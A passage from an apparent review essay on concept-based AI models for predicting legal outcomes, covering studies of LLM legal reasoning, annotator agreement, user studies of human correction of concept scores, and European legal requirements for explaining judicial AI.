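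The test covers ten cases and relies on one expert's judgment. It also tests the model and the extraction method together. In a complaint about delay, the dates in the file show how long the proceedings took, so a network could make sensible use of them even if the extracted fragments look like noise. A concept named "duration" would have made the relevance of the dates clear to the expert.

### Evidence about the wrong person

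In *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied language models with general or legal training, rather than classifiers trained only on outcomes. For each case, two senior legal experts picked ten informative phrases, and a group of 16 experts and volunteers sorted them into relevant, irrelevant and forbidden. Forbidden phrases, such as a description of what another defendant did, should not count at all.

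A computer can blank out ten phrases in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Chen and colleagues recorded the model's score for its judgment on these versions and broke the score down into the effects of single phrases and of combinations. For two phrases, the simplest kind of combined effect is:

effect of *a* and *b* together = *v*(both) − *v*(*a* only) − *v*(*b* only) + *v*(neither)

Here *v* is the score. Suppose it is 0 with neither phrase, 0.5 with "chased" alone, 0.7 with "with an axe" alone and 2.0 with both. The combination then adds 0.8 beyond what the phrases add separately. Chen and colleagues counted such an effect as reliable if the phrases included a relevant one and no forbidden one.

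In one example, Andy chases Charlie with an axe, bites him and injures him slightly, and Bob then kills Charlie with a shovel. SaulLM, a model trained on English legal texts, correctly gave "assault" as the judgment for Andy. But "with a shovel" added 0.93 to that judgment's score and "death" subtracted 1.04, although both concern Bob. Weighted by size, only 41.5% of the effects were reliable. Across the four models and five collections of cases, including Strasbourg judgments, more than half were unreliable.

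SaulLM's output also changed with the occupation of a robbery victim. It was "robbery" when the victim was a judge and "not mentioned" when the victim was a volunteer.

The finding depends partly on how the group sorted the phrases. They treated "had an argument" as irrelevant to the assault, but a lawyer might consider it background to the attack. The models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and a larger model might not confuse Andy with Bob. Still, the example shows a mistake that measuring accuracy alone would miss, because the judgment was correct.

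### Factors inside language models

A model that makes such mistakes might still contain the information it needed. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) tests whether CATO's 26 trade secret factors can be read from the internal values of three small open models. Zhang and Ashley had a language model write short passages that each express one factor, varying the industry and style. For example, several passages describe companies that kept specifications on a shared drive without access controls, which illustrates the factor "no security measures". The collection has 6,992 passages with a factor and 901 without any.

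Zhang and Ashley ran the passages through each model and recorded the internal values at three layers, about a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. For each factor, they trained a linear classifier on these values to distinguish passages with the factor from the rest. At the best of the three layers, the AUC on new passages was at least 0.998 for every factor in every model.

They also trained classifiers on only one or five features from sparse autoencoders, which gave 16,384 to 65,536 candidates depending on the model. The table gives the average AUC over the 26 factors at the middle layer.

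| Features used | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five chosen at random | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
| The best one | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| The best five | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.986 |

A few features therefore hold most of the information about a factor. Some related factors share a feature. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature was the best predictor both of whether someone could reverse-engineer the product and of whether the defendant had done so. Both factors favour the defendant, but only the second concerns the defendant's conduct, so a lawyer who needed to prove that conduct could not rely on this feature alone.

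A classifier that only counted words and pairs of words also separated the passages almost perfectly, so the models' near-perfect scores don't show whether they encoded the legal pattern or just the vocabulary that usually goes with it. Zhang and Ashley propose testing models on passages that keep the wording but change the legal facts, for example by having someone other than the plaintiff take the security measures. The example of Andy and Bob suggests that such passages would be a much harder test.

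Finding a factor inside a model also doesn't show that the model uses it. To test that, researchers would have to suppress the feature and see whether the model's answers change, which Zhang and Ashley leave to future work. Developers could avoid the question by using linear classifiers like these as the concept predictor and passing only their outputs to a readable label predictor. But they would first need to know how well the classifiers work on real case files, which are longer and contain several factors and disputed facts.

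### Asking models to label concepts

Developers can also ask a language model directly whether a concept applies, but an early test on real judgments went badly. The test came from *AnnoCaseLaw* (Sesodia, Petrova and colleagues, 2025), which collected 471 cases about negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone. Most of the cases came from appeals and supreme courts in Arkansas, Illinois and New Mexico. Over several months, three final-year law students marked the parts of each judgment and labelled 36 legal concepts, meeting weekly to keep their standards consistent.

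GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro read the full judgments, including the court's reasoning, but did no better than random guessing on the 36 concepts. When Sesodia and colleagues combined these into three broad concepts, the models did only slightly better than guessing on average. They did better than guessing on "contributory negligence" (the injured person was also careless) and worse on "duty of care".

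Sesodia and colleagues suggest that the models confused concepts the parties had argued about with concepts the court had confirmed. Almost any negligence judgment discusses whether the defendant owed a duty of care, so a model that answers "yes" whenever the topic comes up will often be wrong. Staliūnaitė and colleagues' labels also left out this distinction between argued and confirmed concepts. The distinction is essential for a concept bottleneck model because a topic by itself does not favour either side.

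The models had short prompts and no examples, and much stronger models have since replaced them, so the result is weak evidence of what a developer could achieve now. Zhang and Ashley's study used newer models for labelling and got far better results. DeepSeek-V4-Flash checked each passage against all 26 factor definitions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 settled disagreements. A human audit confirmed the labels for 217 of 220 passages.

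That is an agreement of 98.6%, but under very favourable conditions. A language model had written each passage, in two to four sentences, to express a particular factor. Zhang and Ashley also discarded any passage if the labelling did not confirm its intended factor, which would have removed many of the unclear ones. Those are the passages a lawyer would want help with in a real file. The two studies do not show how well current models label concepts in full judgments, so a developer would have to measure this for the area of law in question.

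### Discovering factors without a list

Researchers spent years compiling the list of factors for trade secret law. In *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors* (JURIX 2024), Gray, Savelka and colleagues tried to produce such a list from judgments alone. Their 173 cases concern whether police who had stopped a car had reasonable grounds to suspect drug trafficking.

The method has four steps:

1. A language model finds the part of each judgment that contains the court's analysis and conclusion.
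2. A language model reads 50 of these extracts in batches of ten and proposes factors. The prompt explains what a factor is, using an example from trade secret law.
3. A person or a language model merges duplicates and rewrites the definitions.
4. A language model labels the cases with the finished list, and a statistical model predicts from the labels whether the court found the suspicion reasonable.

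The table compares these lists with one that experts compiled. It shows the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The linear model is a regression that penalises large weights.

| Who finished the list | Who labelled the cases | Linear model | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Expert | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Experts | Llama 3 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
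| Experts | GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Person without expertise in the area | Llama 3 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Person without expertise in the area | GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Language model | Llama 3 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Language model | GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.20 |

With the experts' list, Llama's labels were nearly as useful as an expert's, while GPT-4o's were clearly worse. In most comparisons, the lists that a language model had finished did badly with either set of labels. Some of their factors were too broad, such as "unusual behavior", and others were too narrow. The test set had only about 35 cases, so small differences in the table mean little. The labels came from the court's own analysis, and labels from a police report would probably predict less well.

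Every list, whether finished by a person or a language model, included the officer's training and experience. Judgments in this area often mention this factor, but it bears on the officer's credibility and is not a ground for suspecting the driver. A model that counted it against the defendant would be making a legal error, even if its explanation was readable. One advantage of having a list is that an expert could quickly remove the factor.

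The method also proposed a factor that the experts' list lacked, the use of disguise, such as wrapping packages in Christmas paper to look like an ordinary traveller. Gray and colleagues traced it to a passage, previously unknown to them, in a Pennsylvania case. They consider it a plausible new factor, or part of the existing one for suspicious luggage, depending on whether other judges have relied on it. Language models may therefore be more useful for suggesting additions to an expert's list than for replacing it.

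### Reasoning with factors that are already known

Lawyers must reason with factors as well as find them. Zhang and colleagues tested whether models can reason with CATO's factors when the prompt lists them. Each task had 253 problems, and each problem gave a current case and a precedent, with four factors for each case. Two of the tasks also included CATO's hierarchy of legal concerns. A program computed the correct answers from formal rules.

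All six models found every distinction between the two cases. When asked whether a particular distinction could be emphasised or downplayed, the five that reason at length before answering scored between 65% and 92%, with GPT-5 the highest. The last task was to list all the significant distinctions, meaning those that one side can emphasise and the other cannot downplay. The best model, a reasoning version of Qwen3, gave the right list in 34% of the problems, and the weakest of the five did so in 11%. Qwen3 without extended reasoning got none right.

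In the last task, one missing or extra distinction makes the whole answer wrong. In one example, gpt-oss-120b overlooked a link between a factor and a legal concern, so it treated a distinction as significant when the other side could have downplayed it. On the emphasis task, GPT-5 reasoned longer when it was wrong, using 4,456 tokens on average compared with 3,081 when it was right, probably because it spent longer on the harder problems.

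These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But a hybrid tool need not depend on such improvement, because a language model finds the factors and ordinary code then applies the rules. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025) compared a hybrid of this kind with a single prompt that contained all the cases. On invented credit card applications, the hybrid did better only when the new application involved many factors. With few factors, the language model could do the whole task itself.

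### How far lawyers agree

Every test of a concept predictor compares its output with human labels, so it matters how far people agree on those labels. In *Annotating Legal Cases from the European Court of Human Rights*, Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe two studies on Article 6. In the first, 27 final-year law students read the legal reasoning in judgments and recorded which concepts of the Article 6 domain model applied. In the second, 41 students of law or computer science read only the facts and predicted whether the Court had found a violation. About half of the 41 had the domain model to help them.

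| Task | Text | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label concepts | Court's reasoning | 90% | 0.57 |
| Predict outcome, with domain model | Facts | 71% | 0.26 |
| Predict outcome, without it | Facts | 69% | 0.24 |

Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the concepts, the observed agreement of 0.899 and the kappa of 0.574 imply a chance agreement of about 0.76. Chance agreement is presumably this high because most concepts do not come up in most cases, and annotators who leave the same box blank count as agreeing. Students who had taken a course on the Convention agreed only slightly more than the others (0.60 against 0.58).

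The conditions in the first study made agreement more likely. The students had practised in groups with the organisers, and they discussed their work after every hour of labelling. They also read the Court's reasons for its decision. A tool that predicts a judgment has only the facts, and neither study measured how much people agree on the concepts when they read only the facts. The low agreement on outcomes suggests that agreement on the concepts could be much lower in that case, although the students in the second study had also received less guidance. Mumford and colleagues note that they had no labels from legal experts to compare with the students' labels.

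Disagreement limits what a concept predictor can score. Suppose each question has one right answer, yes or no, and each annotator independently gives it with probability *q*. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong:

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.899

This gives a *q* of about 0.947, so a perfect predictor would appear wrong 5.3% of the time when tested against one student's labels.

If the disagreements come from accidental mistakes, adding annotators solves the problem. A majority vote of three would be right 99% of the time under the same assumptions. But lawyers also disagree because a concept is open to argument, and a vote doesn't remove that kind of disagreement. If 60% of lawyers consider a delay unreasonable, no answer a predictor gives can match a randomly chosen lawyer more than 60% of the time.

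Real disputes probably contain more of these questions than the 90% suggests. Parties seldom go to court over whether a concept applies when the answer is obvious, and most of the agreement in the study may come from concepts that nobody had raised. Staliūnaitė and colleagues report that a 2023 study by Xu and others also found little agreement among experts about which passages explain an outcome. In Namazov and colleagues' evaluation, four legal experts had to work through twelve pilot decisions before they settled on when a passage "supports" a conclusion. Even the language model that agreed most with the second expert, Llama 3.1, had a kappa of only 0.40 on whether passages were sufficient, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71.

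Splitting a concept into narrower questions about dates and adjournments, as Collenette and colleagues propose, should also reduce disagreement. Somebody still has to decide how many months are too many, but that decision becomes part of the rule that combines the answers, where a user can see it.

For concepts that are hard to break down this way, developers can keep the disagreement in the labels. If three of five lawyers find that the authorities were inactive, developers can train the predictor on a score of 0.6 instead of 1. The score would estimate the share of lawyers who would say yes, and the software would have to make that clear. A lawyer who sees 0.6 would know to prepare an argument on the point before relying on the prediction.

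## Do people decide better when they see the concepts?

Most proposals for concept-based models in law leave the decision to a person, so the benefit depends on what people do with the scores. Koh and colleagues only simulated users' corrections. Researchers have since tested concept models with real users, mainly outside law.

Advice from software helps people only if they accept it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023) separately measures how often people follow correct advice and how often they override wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is called overreliance. In earlier experiments, explanations sometimes helped people rely on advice appropriately and sometimes caused "blind trust".

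### Phishing emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues tested their phishing model with 363 people in the UK. Another 342 people used a similar model to tell two species of sparrow apart in photographs. Each person judged ten items, chosen so that the model was right on eight and wrong on two. Nobody learned whether their answers were correct.

The researchers assigned participants to one of four levels of support. One group had no help, and a second saw only the model's label. A third also saw six boxes, one for each concept, which were blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if not. The fourth could also click a box to change it and see whether the label changed. The table shows how often each group was right.

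| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

In both tasks, people who saw the concepts did better than people who worked alone. They also scored two points higher on emails and three or four points higher on birds than people who saw only the model's label, but these differences could be due to chance. Anyone who accepted every label would have scored 80%, only three points below the best groups.

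When the model was wrong, people with fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people with only the label. The averages imply that both groups scored about 87% on the other emails, so the concepts seem to have helped people catch errors without making them doubt correct labels. But the 13-point difference was barely significant (p = 0.047), and people who could change the concepts did not do significantly better than the label-only group when the model was wrong, although they saw the same concepts.

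The results differed on the bird task. The values in the last column are estimates from the published averages and could be off by four or five points, except for the reported 60%.

| Support | Birds the model got right | Birds the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and concepts that users can change | 89% | 60% |

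All three kinds of support helped when the model was right. When it was wrong, people with support appear to have done worse than people without it, and those with fixed concepts did worst. None of the differences in the last column was statistically significant, but the pattern is consistent with overreliance. A list of detected features can make a label more convincing even when the label is wrong.

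### How people used the corrections

People were more likely to change a concept if the model had got it wrong. In the email task, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the correct ones. In the bird task, they changed 33% and 5%. This is encouraging, but they still left most of the model's concept errors unchanged.

Of the people who could change concepts, 36% in the email task and 35% in the bird task never did. Excluding them made no difference to the email results. In the bird task, it raised the group's accuracy from 83% to 86%, significantly better than the label-only group's 79%. On the birds the model got wrong, it raised the group's accuracy from 60% to 65%.

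The people who chose to click may have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole gain, because leaving out the non-users produced no gain in the email task. Their argument is only partly convincing, because careful people would benefit more from checking concepts that are easy to check. The same self-selection could therefore produce a gain in the bird task and none in the email task.

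The results for corrections followed the same pattern. People were right about 88% of the birds for which they changed at least one concept and 79% of the others. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%.

People's overall trust in the model did not differ significantly among the three supported groups in either task, whether or not they saw the concepts. But those who had changed at least one concept agreed less than the label-only groups that the system could do the task better than a novice. Their median rating was 3.5 out of 7 for emails and 4 for birds, compared with 4 and 5. They may have noticed mistakes they would have missed with the label alone. However, the model was right on 80% of the items and people working alone on 73% to 76%, so the lower ratings were not clearly more accurate.

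Concept errors can also lead people to reject good advice. In an exploratory analysis of the bird data, people who could not change the concepts seemed less likely to accept a correct label when more of the concepts were wrong, while people who could change them showed no such tendency. The difference between the groups just reached significance, but the effect within each group did not. If this result holds up, a legal tool should let a lawyer correct a wrongly marked concept such as "delay by the applicant", because the error may otherwise lead the lawyer to reject a correct prediction.

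### Why the email task is closer to law

Lawyers who use a prediction tool already know how to read a case file and will often have an opinion before they see the tool's prediction. Many of the concepts they work with are also open to argument. The email task was similar in both respects. Its concepts included "problem alert", "time pressure" and "operational tone", and two of the researchers, working independently, agreed on only 74% of the concept labels. They agreed on 90% for birds, where the concepts were visible features such as a striped chest.

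Bogani and colleagues think these features explain the weaker email results. People who are sure of their answer have little reason to consult an explanation, and participants gave the highest possible confidence rating for 25% of emails but 12% of birds. Fuzzy concepts are also harder to check. If a user and the model disagree about whether an email has an "operational tone", the user can't tell whether the model made a mistake or used a different threshold.

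The researchers' supplementary results suggest another reason. The label predictor classified 93% of the test emails correctly when given the correct value of every concept, hardly more than the 92.3% it achieved with the concepts the model detected. For birds, correct concepts raised accuracy from 81.4% to 100%. Users who corrected every concept would therefore have gained very little from the updated labels for emails, but could have gained much more for birds. These figures come from the full test sets, not the items participants saw, so they don't show how much each reason contributed.

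If the second reason matters most, the result is less discouraging for law, as long as the list of concepts is nearly complete. Correct scores on the Court's own criteria might predict its decisions better than six email features detect fraud.

Some of the email concepts were also unreliable. According to the dataset's own labels, the model detected only 7% of the emails that asked the recipient to open an attachment and 24% of those that asked for a reply. People could therefore learn little about the email from a grey box for "attachment interaction."

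The boxes also left out the strength of each detection, which the label predictor used. Each box was either blue or grey, and the instructions warned participants that the same combination of boxes could lead to different labels. Two clients of a law firm could therefore see identical boxes and get different predictions, with nothing in the display to explain the difference. If the label predictor used hard (binary) scores instead, identical boxes would give the same prediction.

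Concepts might add less in legal work than in the email task. The researchers removed senders' addresses and replaced names, because people could otherwise have spotted fraud from clues that the model did not use. A lawyer has the whole file, including facts that are on no list of concepts, and would consider the concepts alongside everything else they know.

### Dermatologists and card players

Experts might use concepts better than members of the public do. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* with 12 doctors and trainees specialising in dermatology. Each participant examined ten photographs showing either a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless growth. The model used 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", to predict whether the growth was malignant, and was right on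 70% of the photographs. All 12 participants could adjust the concepts with sliders.

The doctors were right 78.3% of the time, which is better than the model alone. None of them worked without the model, so the study can't show whether the model helped. Seven of the 12 doctors made a total of 93 changes, only 14 of which changed the predicted label. Doctors who made changes were right on 78.6% of the photographs, and those who made none were right on 78.0%.

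Furby and colleagues suggest that correcting the model's concepts helped doctors trust it to the right degree. On photographs where doctors changed concepts, they agreed with the model's first prediction 66% of the time, close to its accuracy of 70%. On the other photographs, they agreed 82% of the time, which the researchers interpret as too much trust. But a doctor who already doubts a prediction is more likely to look for a wrong concept, so the doubt may have caused the corrections. Also, agreeing with a model about as often as it is right helps only if the disagreements are about the cases it got wrong.

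The researchers also had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with advice from a model. Its concepts described the cards, such as the total of the player's hand. One version recommended the best move 98.9% of the time, and a deliberately weakened version did so 81.3% of the time. Seeing the concepts improved the players' choices compared with seeing only the recommendation, from 84.6% to 91.0% with the better model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the weaker one. Being able to change the concepts did not significantly improve their choices further, and 29 of the 52 players who could change them never did.

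Players agreed with the model in 86.7% of the moves where they changed concepts, compared with 77.1% of the others. Part of this difference arises because a player who moved a slider might see several recommendations, and choosing any of them counted as agreement. Even so, players agreed with the model's final recommendation more often than with its first, and their choices did not improve significantly. The researchers take this as a sign of overreliance.

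These groups had only 13 players each, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. It still raises a doubt about the simulated corrections that Koh and colleagues reported. The doctors' changes usually made the concept scores more accurate, but the model's predictions mostly did not improve. People do not correct every wrong concept, and the ones they notice may not be the ones that affect its predictions.

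Human corrections have worked well in at least one text task. Furby and colleagues cite a system that recommended documents based on concepts, some supplied by users and some generated automatically. When users edited the concept values, the recommendations became 20% to 47% more accurate. Users probably know what they want to read better than any model does, but a lawyer deciding whether the authorities were inactive has no such advantage and must check the case file.

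### How many concepts people can check

Checking which concepts are present takes time, and people do it less reliably when the list is longer. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) recruited 125 people online and showed them photographs of places such as bedrooms. Participants marked which concepts on a list were present, then used a weighted sum of the concepts to guess which of four labels a model had chosen. One group saw example images for each label instead.

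| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts present that people recognised | Correct guesses of the model's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | | 60.0% |

With 32 concepts, people spent less time on each one (1.4 seconds instead of 2.2) and missed more of them. The longer lists did not help them predict what the model would do. Even eight concepts gave only a small advantage over example images, which took less time.

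When participants could choose the length of an explanation, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% wanted 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend a limit of 32. This limit reflects what participants preferred, but they were already worse at recognizing concepts with 16 than with 8. Bogani and colleagues used only six concepts, partly because of this research.

A concept bottleneck model fills in the scores itself, so a user has less to do than these participants did. But checking whether a legal concept applies takes far longer than checking whether a photograph shows a sofa. If each concept took five minutes, a lawyer would need 20 minutes for the four in the invented Article 6 example and two and a half hours for the 30 factors in *Marguš v. Croatia*. Few lawyers would spend that long checking a prediction, so they would probably check only the most influential scores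 in a long list.

### Explained court rulings and the intention to appeal

Researchers studying AI in legal settings have mostly tested whether explanations make people accept decisions, rather than whether they help people decide better. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, published by ResponseSource on 10 November 2026, announced a study in which researchers from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a court case decided with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, a second read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

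The table gives the average ratings on a seven-point scale. Cognitive trust is confidence that the process is reliable, and affective trust is emotional confidence in it.

| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust | 2.82 | 4.22 | +1.40 |
| Affective trust | 2.72 | 3.60 | +0.88 |
| Intention to appeal, told how the AI worked | 5.26 | 4.46 | −0.80 |
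| Intention to appeal, told how it reached the recommendation | 5.26 | 4.33 | −0.93 |

These are large changes on a seven-point scale, but the release gives no standard deviations, so readers can't compare the changes with effects in other studies. The researchers found that explanations worked mainly by making people feel that the court respected them, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust.

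The study probably grew out of an earlier project on public acceptance of legal AI. Marius Claudy, the marketing researcher quoted in the release, and the legal scholar Brian Barry advertised on FindAPhD for a doctoral student to work on that project under their supervision. They proposed a survey of lawyers and the public, followed by experiments on what determines people's trust in such tools. Barry now works at Trinity College Dublin, and a key question in his research is whether people will trust and accept AI in the justice system, according to the college's *AI and the future of judicial systems*.

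Acceptance matters to courts because they depend on losing parties to comply. The explanations raised trust, but the release reports no measure of whether the imagined decision was right, so it gives no evidence that the added trust was warranted. Explaining how the AI worked in general reduced the intention to appeal nearly as much as explaining the recommendation itself, though only the second explanation could help someone find an error in their own case.

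Being less inclined to appeal harms a litigant who lost because of a mistake. A useful explanation would make litigants less likely to appeal sound decisions and more likely to appeal unsound ones. The experiment, as the release describes it, could not distinguish these effects. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, a 2025 legal analysis, starts from the opposite concern, that litigants may find it hard to contest opaque AI in courtrooms.

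Other experiments also measured acceptance. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people generally considered human judges fairer than AI judges, but that the gap narrowed when the AI's decisions were easier to interpret. This finding concerns perceived fairness, and a persuasive but unfaithful explanation might have the same effect.

### Advice on sentences and reoffending

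Two experiments from Eindhoven University of Technology come closer to testing decisions. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), participants estimated prison terms in 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI. The researchers varied how accurate the advice was and whether its explanations sounded human. People trusted accurate advice more, and their trust in it grew over the 20 cases. Human-like explanations had no general effect on trust but increased it when the advice was accurate.

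In *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) extended this work by having participants estimate each sentence before and after seeing the advice. The change between the two estimates shows how much a person relied on the advice. Participants relied more on the accurate model, and human-like explanations increased reliance only for that model. A replication gave similar results.

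This result is more encouraging than the Dublin study's because trust responded to the quality of the advice. An explanation that increases reliance only on a good model could improve decisions. However, the AI was simulated, and its explanations were not lists of concepts that people could check or correct. The findings also concern a model that was accurate or inaccurate overall, whereas a judge or lawyer more often faces a generally good model that is wrong about one case. People using the bird model had trouble in that situation.

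The wording of an explanation can also affect decisions. Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025), in *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, asked people to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years. An AI supplied a risk score and its reasons, first in a neutral tone and later in another, such as a formal or authoritative one. Whether the tone changed people's predictions depended on their characteristics, such as age and personality. Concept scores leave less room for this influence than written reasons, provided the software shows the scores plainly and doesn't have a language model turn them into persuasive prose.

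### The missing tests with lawyers and judges

No published experiment appears to have tested whether lawyers or judges decide better with a concept-based tool. None of the earlier user studies that Bogani and colleagues review involved lawyers or judges. Collenette and colleagues asked lawyers only for their opinions of the admissibility tool.

The gap extends to legal AI more generally. The Nuffield Foundation's review *AI and justice* (July 2026) found no study of how AI assistance in the UK justice system affected the people whose cases it was used in. The evaluations it examined relied on users' reports of time saved and satisfaction, and tested the tools on narrow tasks in controlled conditions.

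The phishing study is therefore among the closest available evidence, but legal work differs from it in ways that could change the result in either direction. Lawyers have a professional duty to check what they rely on, so more of them might correct the concepts. They also know the law far better than the participants knew phishing, and may rely on their own judgment instead. The participants read emails of fewer than 400 words with six concepts each, while a lawyer would have to check the scores against a file that may be hundreds of pages long.

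## Can concepts supply the reasons the law requires?

European law can entitle people to reasons for a decision even if those reasons do not improve the decision. The main rules for software that helps decide cases come from the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and AI Act. They cover different decisions and require different kinds of explanation, so a concept model could satisfy one but not another.

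### What European law requires

The European Court of Human Rights treats a reasoned judgment as part of a fair hearing under Article 6 of the Convention, although the article does not mention reasons. In *H. v. Belgium* (1987), a disbarred lawyer had asked to rejoin the profession, which Belgian law allowed only in "exceptional circumstances". The bar's council answered that there were none. The court found a breach of Article 6, partly because the council had not explained why the circumstances the lawyer relied on did not qualify. It considered reasons especially necessary because the phrase "exceptional circumstances" was so imprecise.

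*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* cites this case and *Ruiz-Mateos v. Spain* (1993), which concerns the duty of courts to disclose the relevant documents they hold. When the paper appeared in December 2025, no case law had clarified what either duty means for judicial AI.

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it sent her a score that suggested very good credit.

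The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. The right exists mainly to let people contest the decision, and operators must explain even complex systems.

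This right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so it appears not to apply to software that advises a human judge. But according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a company "draws strongly" on it when agreeing or ending a contract. A prediction that judges almost always followed might count too, although that case concerned contracts, not courts.

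The AI Act applies more directly. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI, including systems that help judicial authorities interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. That part of the list does not cover software that a law firm uses to advise clients. Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system clear enough for its users to interpret the output. Article 14 requires them to design it so that people can oversee it, notice when they are trusting it too readily, and override it. Under Article 86, anyone significantly harmed by a resulting decision can demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even when a human makes the decision.

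Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reasoned judgment (Convention, Article 6) | Applies |
| Explanation of solely automated decisions (GDPR) | Applies |
| Clear output and human oversight (AI Act, Articles 13 and 14) | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
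| Explanation of decisions that used high-risk AI (AI Act, Article 86) | Applies on paper, probably with little effect yet |

Article 86 is not among the exceptions in the Act's amended Article 113, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. A court could read the provisions differently. Systems that public authorities start using before December 2027 may have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly.

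Some tools for judges may be exempt from the high-risk rules, because the Act excludes certain systems that only prepare material for a human assessment. A developer might argue that scoring concepts is preparatory, but that argument would be hard to defend if the software also recommended an outcome. The European Commission has published draft guidance on which systems count as high-risk, and Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, advises companies to study it despite the delay.

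### Testing the Article 6 example

Suppose a national court used the invented Article 6 model to help decide whether the dismissal case had taken too long. The model's table of scores and weights would not be a reasoned judgment, because a score of 0.8 for "inactive authorities" is a conclusion without the dates, evidence or arguments behind it, much like the Belgian council's answer. The judge would still have to identify the idle periods and address the state's explanation for them. But the table could make the hearing fairer if both sides received it before the ruling. The worker could then object to the 0.9 for "delay by the applicant" and show that the employer had requested the adjournments.

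Suppose instead that a ministry compensates people for slow proceedings and lets the software decide alone, so that the GDPR applies. The ministry pays when the probability of a violation is at least 0.70. The worker's probability is 0.50, so the claim fails. The table shows the result of changing one score at a time to the value that most favours the worker.

| Change | New probability | Does the claim succeed? |
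|---|---|---|
| Complex case: 0.2 to 0 | 0.57 | No |
| Delay by the applicant: 0.9 to 0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| Inactive authorities: 0.8 to 1 | 0.65 | No |
| Much at stake: 0.7 to 1 | 0.57 | No |

The ministry could therefore tell the worker in one sentence that the claim failed because the software scored the worker as responsible for much of the delay, and that changing any other single score would have left the result the same. This is close to what the Court of Justice suggested. A black-box model that reads the whole file has no such short list of scores to change and test.

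The sentence would still be incomplete, because the court also said that people must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used. A score for delay does not identify the documents behind it, so the ministry would have to add the relevant passages. The requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied" also rules out an explanation that is merely plausible. If the scores leak information about the label, a sentence about the named concepts may not describe what the software did.

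An expert appointed by the national court in Vienna recommended fuller disclosure. The expert's list included the customer's personal data, the formula, her value on each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. It also included scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the agency's account. A concept table already contains the formula and the values, so its operator could provide much of this list with little effort.

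That is also a commercial risk for a company. Four weights are easy to copy, so a vendor may want to claim them as a trade secret. Under the ruling, the vendor must then show them to a regulator or court, which decides how much the affected person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access that would reveal a trade secret, but the Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

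Concept models fit the AI Act's requirements fairly well. A judge can interpret four named scores, and correcting one is a form of oversight. The developer would also have to supply information about accuracy, ideally for each concept. The scores could help a court explain the software's role under Article 86, but the judge would have to explain the main elements of the decision, since he or she might have rejected the recommendation or agreed with it on other grounds.

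### What concepts make easier to dispute

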